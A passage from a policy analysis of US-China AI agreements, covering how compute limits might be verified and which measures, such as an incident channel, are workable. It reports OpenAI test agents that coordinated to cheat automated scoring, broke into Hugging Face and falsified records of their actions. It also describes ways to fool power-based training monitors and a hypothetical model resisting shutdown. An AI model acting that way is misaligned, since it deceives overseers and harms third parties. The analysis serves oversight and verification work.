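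Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cited Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI identified which companies owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten thought further research could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would be among the last to be found, and a million chips would be enough for nearly 500 clusters the size of DeepSeek's.

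Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located buildings holding just 15% of the total, although it searched only for very large sites.

### Finding hidden sites

Data centers need cooling equipment, which is visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. One program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones.

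Cooling equipment is little help in finding small sites, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. Electricity records are not much more useful. By one estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but a container with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of such businesses.

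Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as limits get lower. A secret site of 1,000 chips would have to go unnoticed for 11 months to break a limit of 10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁴ would ban more dangerous models, but the same site could break it after going unnoticed for only 33 days.

The estimate of 10,000 chips comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably detect more. But a government trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find than an ordinary data center. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hiding a site does involve people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues gave the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss but only a few companies know how to build.

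### Learning what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to know whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers, which is called inference. The chips' electric current provides some evidence. In training, a chip processes a batch of data, works out how each parameter should change and then updates the parameters. The update, a step that inference doesn't have, depends mostly on the speed of the memory, so the processor briefly draws less power.

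In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways, for example by mixing it with inference. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them. It detected the fourth, which updates only a small part of the model at a time, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A further test that looked for a dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

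A program that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a program only what permitted work looks like, so that it would flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

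The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that secretly adding 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes could stop the monitor from detecting training disguised in one particular way, without setting off any alarm. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but in this case the monitor would still have detected ordinary training and appeared to work.

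Both experiments used an H200 hosted by the hardware company Amodo, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Nobody has shown that the methods work across a data center with 100,000 chips. Telling training from inference is also less informative than it sounds, because much of the work of improving a model can look like serving customers. In the method used to train R1, for example, the model generates 16 attempts at each problem before its weights change.

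### Checking what goes in and out

Inspectors can learn more from a data center's network traffic, and a Cold War precedent shows how they might do so without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, and neither team needed to see how the other country built its missiles.

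*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gate for data. A device on the cables between the data center and the outside world computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work to check whether the declared model produced those results.

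Random checks are enough because a cheat cannot know which records the inspectors will choose. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however much traffic there is.

This gate would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would also have to watch the doors, because someone could carry a model out on a portable drive. V3's 671 billion parameters would fit on one at one byte each. A company could also use the secret model inside the building, for instance to do AI research, and bring out only a few pages of findings.

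Cankaya and colleagues estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. A related working paper, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposed that each government rerun the work on chips it trusts and that the two then compare results.

Some verification hardware already exists, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots. Amodo is fitting network taps, which copy passing data, to a rack of H200s and rerunning samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put instruments on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat them. The red team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which matters because both companies have an interest in showing that verification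 is possible.

### Six layers, and when they would be ready

Baker and colleagues grouped the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks by itself:

| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of its work | Some chips have basic versions, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
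| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips or leaving the site | Designs and pilots |
| Physical sensors | Probes measure power, heat or radio emissions | Experiments on single chips |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | In use now |

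The three layers that work today are cheap and familiar. They depend on people, and a large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini model. An informant could also expose an attempt to tamper with the chips or sensors.

It is hard to know how much to rely on whistleblowers. A government could give the forbidden work to a small, loyal, closely watched team, and the team could get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco who reported a violation to the other country's inspectors might also be charged with espionage. Baker and colleagues proposed regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reports and rewards. These measures would work only if both governments protected people who exposed their violations.

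Baker and colleagues gave no dates for the technical layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought companies could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and replace much of the existing stock. They expected a few years of serious effort would let governments check compliance with rules on data centers at scale.

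More than a year later, the public work still consists of designs, laboratory experiments and pilots on a few racks. This does not refute the estimate, which depended on a kind of effort that neither government has announced. In July 2026, AI company employees who asked for such tools wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress, Fortune reported. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), there was no prototype for a more ambitious proposal, which would prevent a large training run from starting until every party had approved it with a cryptographic key.

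Harack and colleagues saw a chance to make quick use of the security features that chips already have. Baker and colleagues doubted that these features would withstand a determined government, noting that researchers had found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, since the country under inspection would own the chips and could take them apart.

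### Why a fixed limit wears out

A limit on training compute is a proxy for a limit on danger, and it becomes a worse proxy over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses one because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base the rules on proof that a model is safe.

Better algorithms are the most obvious reason cheating would become harder to detect. If they cut the operations needed to train an equally good model by about two-thirds each year, as MIRI estimates, developers could have matched V3 with fewer than 10²⁴ operations about 13 months after its release. At the slower rate that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, that would have taken a little over two years. After five years at MIRI's rate, a training run that would take 16 chips almost six years today would take them nine days.

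Progress might slow under a treaty, because researchers find many of these improvements by running large experiments. But governments would still have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would extend it to smaller, less visible sites. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. V3, which used 2,048 chips for two months, barely qualifies.

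Compute used after the main training run is a second problem. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what it had used to train V3, and greatly improved the model's reasoning. If the chips ran as efficiently as before, that was about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, which is over the 10²³ that MIRI's draft allows for further training. If they ran half as efficiently, it was just under. An inspector could therefore know how many chips DeepSeek used, and for how long, and still be unsure whether it had broken the rule. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model without more training, by letting it work longer on each problem.

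Cheats could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ten containers with 100 chips each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month if the links between them slowed training only slightly. Harack and colleagues assumed, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that such training would soon work almost as well as training in one place. Satellites would be of little use in detecting it, but tracking chips from the factory would still help. Informants would too, because ten sites need more staff than one.

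Inspections cannot undo the release of open weights. A limit on new training runs would not affect the copies of V3 and R1 that people have already downloaded, and a small secret project would do better starting from one of those copies than from scratch.

For these reasons Baker and colleagues did not expect verification to hold back any particular ability forever. They thought governments could use it to monitor the most advanced AI, learn about new dangers, and prepare defenses before the same abilities reached everyone else.

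### Promises that are easier or harder to check

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement in July 2025:

| Promise | Checkable then? | Checkable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
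| Detect AI emergencies in data centers and respond | No | Maybe |
| Follow rules on computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Follow rules on AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a government that shares knowledge or chips can confirm delivery but has little control over how the other side uses them.

Some narrower promises about models may be easier to check. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a meeting of specialists thought existing methods could prove which version of a model a company is running. This would help with an agreement to test whether models can assist in making biological weapons, because a good result means little if the company tests one model and sells another. Proof of the version would not show that the test itself was adequate.

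Either government can easily test an incident channel by sending a message and seeing who answers. It is much harder to tell whether the other side has kept quiet about an accident. Each government would have to compare the warnings it received with what its intelligence agencies and the press found out.

A promise to keep weapons under human control is the hardest to check, although it is among the few that Washington and Beijing have made. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs an officer's permission to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement soon after they left. For inspectors to examine the software, each military would have to show its rival how its weapons choose targets, and the rival could use that knowledge to fool them.

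The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen therefore depend on each government's own wish to keep people in charge. Governments strongly want human control of nuclear weapons, but they want it less for drones and cyber defenses, where a human decision takes time and the faster side may win.

### What inspectors might learn

Inspections of data centers could expose model weights that were very expensive to produce, unpublished algorithms and customers' private data. A network tap could be used for spying, and a feature that lets a treaty body switch off chips could be used for sabotage. A list of data centers would also show an attacker what to target, although Baker and colleagues pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

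AI companies would want to hire human inspectors, who could then take one company's secrets to another. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies can make $500,000 to $3 million (Uppsala University, 2026).

Most of the remedies replace people with software that both sides have read. An article in Lawfare argued that programmers can write code that keeps only what the check requires, while nobody can guarantee that a person will do the same. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this for testing AI, but they were cooperating, and American and Chinese officials would have to assume that the other side was trying to cheat.

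For a treaty, Harack and colleagues proposed a neutral data center that the two countries would build and guard together. A developer would send in its encrypted model, the inspectors would send in their secret tests, and only the result would come out. A result of only "pass" or "fail" can carry very little stolen information. The taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design offer similar protection. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes have left.

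These methods could reduce the exposure enough for commercial data centers, where the main worry is theft. But the neutral site would hold some of the most valuable models in the world, and each government would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the walls or the chips. They could first use the site to test open-weight models, which are already public, and send secret ones only after each side's best hackers had failed to break in.

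Military data centers are harder to monitor, because even the amount of computing in one could reveal what an armed force is preparing for, and neither government is likely to let the other attach devices to it. If a treaty exempted them, a government could move a forbidden training run onto a base. Harack and colleagues advised both countries to keep ordinary AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. They also suggested studying data centers built in containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before the military moved them to a secret location.

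## What a workable agreement could contain

A workable agreement could begin with small measures that are easy to check, such as answering a hotline, and add stronger ones as checking improves. The early measures would do little to slow a race, but stronger ones need inspection tools that nobody has finished building. The measure closest to working is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026.

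### An incident channel

Each government would promise to warn the other quickly when an AI system causes, or may soon cause, serious harm across borders. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) called this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by letting each rival see more of what the other is doing. She pointed out that the warning channel would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of power. It requires little of either side, which is probably why both accepted it.

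*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a provisional design for a voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about incidents. Neither government could use it to make accusations or gather intelligence. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published the paper after the Beijing summit in May.

**An earlier hotline.** The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because messages had moved too slowly during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Each side wrote in its own language over a teleprinter link, and operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson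 used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying toward the ship were going to investigate, not to join the war.

Chinese officials have left similar lines unanswered. According to Elmgren and Koh, nobody picked up when Americans called the Beijing-Washington hotline after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China did not use a separate line between the two militaries. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice.

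Chinese leaders may have stayed silent because they needed time to decide what to say or wanted to show displeasure, and better equipment would not have solved either problem. A channel can make silence less likely if a duty officer may confirm receipt without asking permission and without accepting the sender's account. Regular use also helps, because a missed test message can reveal a problem before a crisis.

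Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggested copying the talks on safety at sea that the two militaries have held since 1998. They argued that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in it. But China suspended those meetings in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

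Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department run the American end of the channel with help from CAISI, which knows the leading developers. The department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow since 1988. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which oversees security reviews of AI models before release. They preferred civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a dispute.

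So far the Treasury has led for the United States, and China has not said which agency would answer calls, as Wang Zhiyuan (2026) noted in a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu. The president listens to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has a working relationship with He Lifeng but also negotiates tariffs. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Washington kept export controls out of the September talks where it proposed the channel. A channel run by the State Department would be easier to keep separate from trade disputes.

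American companies may not want the Chinese regulator to receive technical details about their models, because it also censors the internet. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so both sides would need night staff with a list of people to wake at the main AI companies.

An agreement could define which incidents trigger an alert. Wang cited a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 306 incidents in July 2026 in which AI escaped its operators' control, or about ten a day. If governments reported them all, the serious ones would be easy to miss.

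Elmgren and Koh would limit alerts to sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and an "urgent large-scale response" is needed. They would exclude attacks that clearly come from a government. But a country whose power grid is failing may not know whether the cause is a hostile government, a criminal or a runaway program. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel should therefore also let a government ask the other whether it is responsible for an incident.

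Wang wrote that the main unsettled question was who decides what counts as a serious threat, because Beijing does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The governments could avoid much of this argument by letting the sender decide when to warn and the recipient decide when to ask. They would still need examples to guide their duty officers. Elmgren and Koh proposed three levels of use, which could look like this:

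| Level | Example | First message |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | An AI agent found a new way out of a test environment, and its developer stopped it there | At the next monthly exchange |
| Warning | Agents have entered another organization's computers, and the developer is not sure it has stopped them all | Within 24 hours |
| Urgent | An AI system is damaging infrastructure in the other country, or its actions could pass for a military attack | Within one hour |

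The deadlines would run from the moment a government learns of the incident, which makes weak domestic reporting rules a problem. No federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to Washington, and China has yet to finish its AI law.

The first urgent message about an AI incident would have to go out before anyone knew the cause. It could state what the AI system is doing, when it started, which networks it might reach, whether the developer has stopped it, and whom to call. It should leave out the model's design and any software flaw that others could still exploit.

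The recipient would confirm receipt within minutes, and the sender would provide updates at fixed times until both agreed that the incident was over. Finding the cause takes much longer. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has said a full investigation could take weeks or months but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Godek and Elmgren propose that officials meet afterward to review what happened.

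A government could also abuse the channel by attacking its rival and then blaming a runaway AI. No wording can prevent that, but an alert need not excuse the attack. The recipient would keep its right to defend itself, and the sender would have to stop the system and later produce records to support its story. If it could not do both, its rival would be much less likely to believe its next alert.

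The two governments could start the channel now, since they have already agreed to it in principle. They need to name the offices, write down a procedure and send the first test message.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation OpenAI ran in July 2026 to test how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. On July 8 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 eventually took part, mostly to discuss how to cheat.

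About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked. The attack wound down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR could not determine.

Elmgren and Koh's definition probably would not have covered the break-in. There is no sign that it endangered anyone's life, and one company's security team could respond to it. Under the three levels above, the break-in would have warranted a warning on July 11, when the agents entered another company's computers. Before that, they were cheating inside OpenAI's own systems, which was a matter for OpenAI and perhaps for American regulators.

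A timely warning would have been difficult. Even if New York's deadline of about 72 hours had run from the start of the attack, it would have expired on July 14, when the attack was over. A 24-hour deadline would have produced a warning on July 12 at best. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so its report does not establish how early the company could have given a warning. Declaring the danger over when the attack ended would have been premature, because agents later compromised OpenAI's infrastructure too.

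A warning could have helped China somewhat. Chinese companies that publish models on Hugging Face, as DeepSeek did with R1, could have replaced their passwords and access keys, compared the published weights with their own copies to look for tampering, and paused automatic downloads. Chinese security agencies could have searched their own networks for similar intrusions. Neither the companies nor the agencies could have stopped the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

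An alert would have mattered more if the agents had chosen a Chinese target. Hundreds of coordinated programs breaking into a Chinese cloud company from American servers would look like a US cyberattack. An alert within the first hour, saying a private company had lost control of a test, might keep Beijing from retaliating. Chinese officials might not believe it, but they could at least check the explanation.

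The public learned of the actual attack because Hugging Face disclosed it. Thorbecke wrote that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later wondered what would have happened if it had stayed silent. A channel is most useful when the victim keeps quiet or does not yet know it has been attacked.

The United States and China should each promise to warn any other country whose systems are at risk, as well as each other. A promise limited to the two of them would not have required a warning to Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, as EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

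### Exchanging testing methods

The two governments would promise to meet regularly and describe how they test models for dangerous abilities. Each could start by sharing a short written summary of the tests it expects developers to run for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and of what happens when a model fails. They could then both test the same open-weight model and compare results.

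Sheehan supports technical exchanges, but if officials found detailed talks too risky, he would have them discuss only their broad approach to testing. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because the participants in the Geneva talks had different expertise. They noted a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders. His presence would give the talks authority, but they would still need people who understand the tests.

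Critics could object that the exchange would improve Chinese models or turn American methods into rules for everyone. They could also object that Chinese companies may have little to report, since only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any model release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures quoted by Thorbecke. That is also a reason to hold the talks, if they lead Chinese officials to ask more of their companies. The exchange can start immediately and needs no new law.

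### Keeping dangerous abilities from non-state actors

An agreement could have each government require developers within its borders to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft, check who uses models with strong hacking or biological abilities, and test such models before release. Both governments could also require DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and the sequences they order. Screening would make it harder to build a biological weapon, even with help from an unrestricted model.

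Open weights are the hardest part of an agreement. Tech Policy Press reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. But a ban on open weights would contradict American policy as well as China's, since the Trump administration's 2025 action plan praised the "geostrategic value" of open models, as MacCarthy and Schonander pointed out.

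A more acceptable rule would apply only to models that fail a test for serious biological or hacking abilities. Their developers could sell access through their own services, where they can block users, but could not publish the weights until they had fixed the problem. Other models would stay free to download. For models near the limit, the governments could require a delay like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3. If open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, a two-month delay would give defenders roughly 30% to 50% more time to repair their software.

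Defenders also need to know what to repair. Anthropic gave about 150 organizations in 15 countries access to Claude Mythos for this purpose, but none in China, and MacCarthy and Schonander thought Chinese access was politically impossible. American companies could still report the flaws they find to whoever maintains the software, including Chinese companies. But a 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to tell the government about flaws in their products within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese government hackers would use such reports before anyone fixed the software.

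In November, Bessent said that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead, AsiaOne reported. The two governments can start with DNA screening and stronger protection for model weights, which neither country's developers have much reason to oppose. A shared rule on publishing weights will take longer, because the governments must first agree on what counts as failing.

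### Human control of military decisions

The basic promise is already in the 2024 nuclear statement and in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting. As of late November 2026, neither side had explained how the wider pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

A near miss suggests what the promise should include. Wang described a CNN story that US analysts used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the American conflict with Iran in spring 2026. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the incident.

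If the account is accurate, people made every decision, so the operation would have complied with a pledge to keep humans involved. The pledge would protect more if it required an officer, before ordering a major operation, to confirm the central claim from a source independent of the AI system. "Major" could at least cover any use of force against the other country's ships, aircraft, satellites or territory. The governments would exempt automated defenses that must react within seconds, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

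Wang suggested that the near miss led to the incident channel, since CNN's report appeared two days before the New York talks. Neither government has connected the two. A boarding at sea should also be discussed on the military crisis line that the two armed forces promised to arrange, rather than on a civilian channel.

A commander gains nothing by boarding the wrong ship, so each side has its own reason to adopt the rule, even though military planners may object that a second check takes time and that the rival could secretly skip it. Trump and Xi could publish a shared sentence on the rule when they meet in Miami in mid-December and leave the definitions to their officials.

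### Notice of very large training runs

Governments already notify each other of some dangerous activities without limiting them. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce tests of long-range missiles at least 24 hours in advance, and China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. An agreement on AI could require each government to report planned training runs above a certain size, giving the developer's name, the approximate amount of compute, the starting month and the body that will test the model. Governments would not have to explain the training method.

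A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a natural starting point, because Biden's canceled reporting rule used it and a Chinese technical framework has a special tier at about that level. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in about a month, while DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about four and a half years.

The rule would affect the two countries differently. American companies would probably file most of the notices because they have a larger share of compute, and people who want to protect the American lead would ask what the United States was getting in return. Beijing might fear that even a few notices would reveal how many advanced chips it had obtained. Either government might speed up its own projects if it learned of a huge one in the other country. Notices would be safer if they also described the planned safety tests, so that each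 side learned about the other's precautions as well as its progress.

Satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, but they cannot see what a data center is computing, so at first each government would have to check the notices against its intelligence about large sites. The United States would also need a law requiring companies to report such training runs to the government. This measure probably cannot start until that law exists, though the two governments could practice by reporting completed runs.

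### Limits that take effect after a warning sign

The two governments could agree now on what would make them slow AI development later. For example, suppose a model copied itself to an outside computer during a test and resisted attempts to shut it off. If a second team confirmed the result, the developer would have to stop training that model for 60 days while experts from both countries studied a summary of the evidence.

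In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) warned that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's advances. That is a reason to choose the response in advance. Some developers may also welcome a common rule. Thorbecke reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September 2026 for "voluntary slowdowns" until companies shared safety standards.

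The hard part is deciding who must stop when a developer finds a warning sign. If only that developer has to pause, every developer has a reason not to look for warning signs. If both countries must pause, a government may suspect that its rival has exaggerated a test result to halt a project it could not match. A compromise would make the developer stop at once but extend the pause to the other country only if that country's own testers could reproduce the danger in a similar model. Both countries would also have to give outside experts a way to confirm that the largest clusters had stopped.

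The Hugging Face case shows how soon a list of warning signs could matter. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. If "deceives its developer" had been on the list, OpenAI might have had to stop in July 2026, but it could have replied that the agents were only trying to pass a badly built test. The governments would need to word the list so that it settles such cases in advance, because they will be harder to judge calmly once an expensive model is at stake.

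The Trump administration would probably resist. Michael Kratsios has rejected "a globalist scheme of control" over the technology, Stan reported, although an agreement between two governments would not create a global regulator. Supporters of a full halt, by contrast, object that the first clear warning might come too late. The two governments could start writing the list now, but the limits would need a binding agreement and tools to check compliance.

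### The measures side by side

| Measure | Form | Ease of checking | Objection from those who put the lead first | Objection from supporters of narrow cooperation | Objection from supporters of binding limits | Objection from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Political commitment | Easy to test, but hard to spot a missing alert | China may not answer | Trade disputes could interrupt it | It prevents nothing | Washington may define "serious" alone |
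| Testing methods | Dialogue | Moderate | It could improve Chinese models | Officials may lack expertise | Nobody has to act on the results | American methods may become the rules |
| Non-state actors | Parallel action | Easy for published weights, hard for security | Chinese safeguards are unreliable | Pressure on open weights could end the talks | It does little about loss of control | It could be a pretext to restrict open models |
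| Human control | Political commitment | Very hard | China could cheat and act faster | Military secrets could stall other talks | It leaves AI development unrestricted | It could expose military procedures |
| Notice of training runs | Political commitment, later binding | Moderate for large sites, hard for small ones | It reveals American plans | It needs more trust | Notice is not a limit | It reveals China's stock of chips |
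| Limits after a warning sign | Binding agreement | Hard | It could cost the United States its lead | It turns talks into bargaining | It may come too late | It could lock China into second place |

### An order for adopting them

The governments could adopt these measures in five steps:

1. Around the Miami summit, name the offices that will run the incident channel, begin daily test messages and publish a shared sentence on human control.
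2. In the first half of 2027, rehearse an alert based on the Hugging Face break-in and exchange written descriptions of safety tests.
3. Pass domestic rules that make developers report serious incidents, protect their weights and test the most capable models before publishing them.
4. Begin giving notice of very large training runs.
5. Attach limits to an agreed list of warning signs.

The governments should move to the next step only when the current one has worked. If Chinese duty officers fail to answer during the rehearsal, or American ones send their alert two days late, the governments should repair the channel before they rely on it for anything larger. They can't start giving notice of training runs until the domestic rules in the third step are in place, because a government can report only what its companies tell it.

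Officials would need to begin drafting the list of warning signs during the first exchanges on testing, and both countries would need to start funding inspection tools immediately, since building them could take years. Otherwise, if a serious warning came in 2027, the two governments would be able to call each other but unable to check whether either had stopped.
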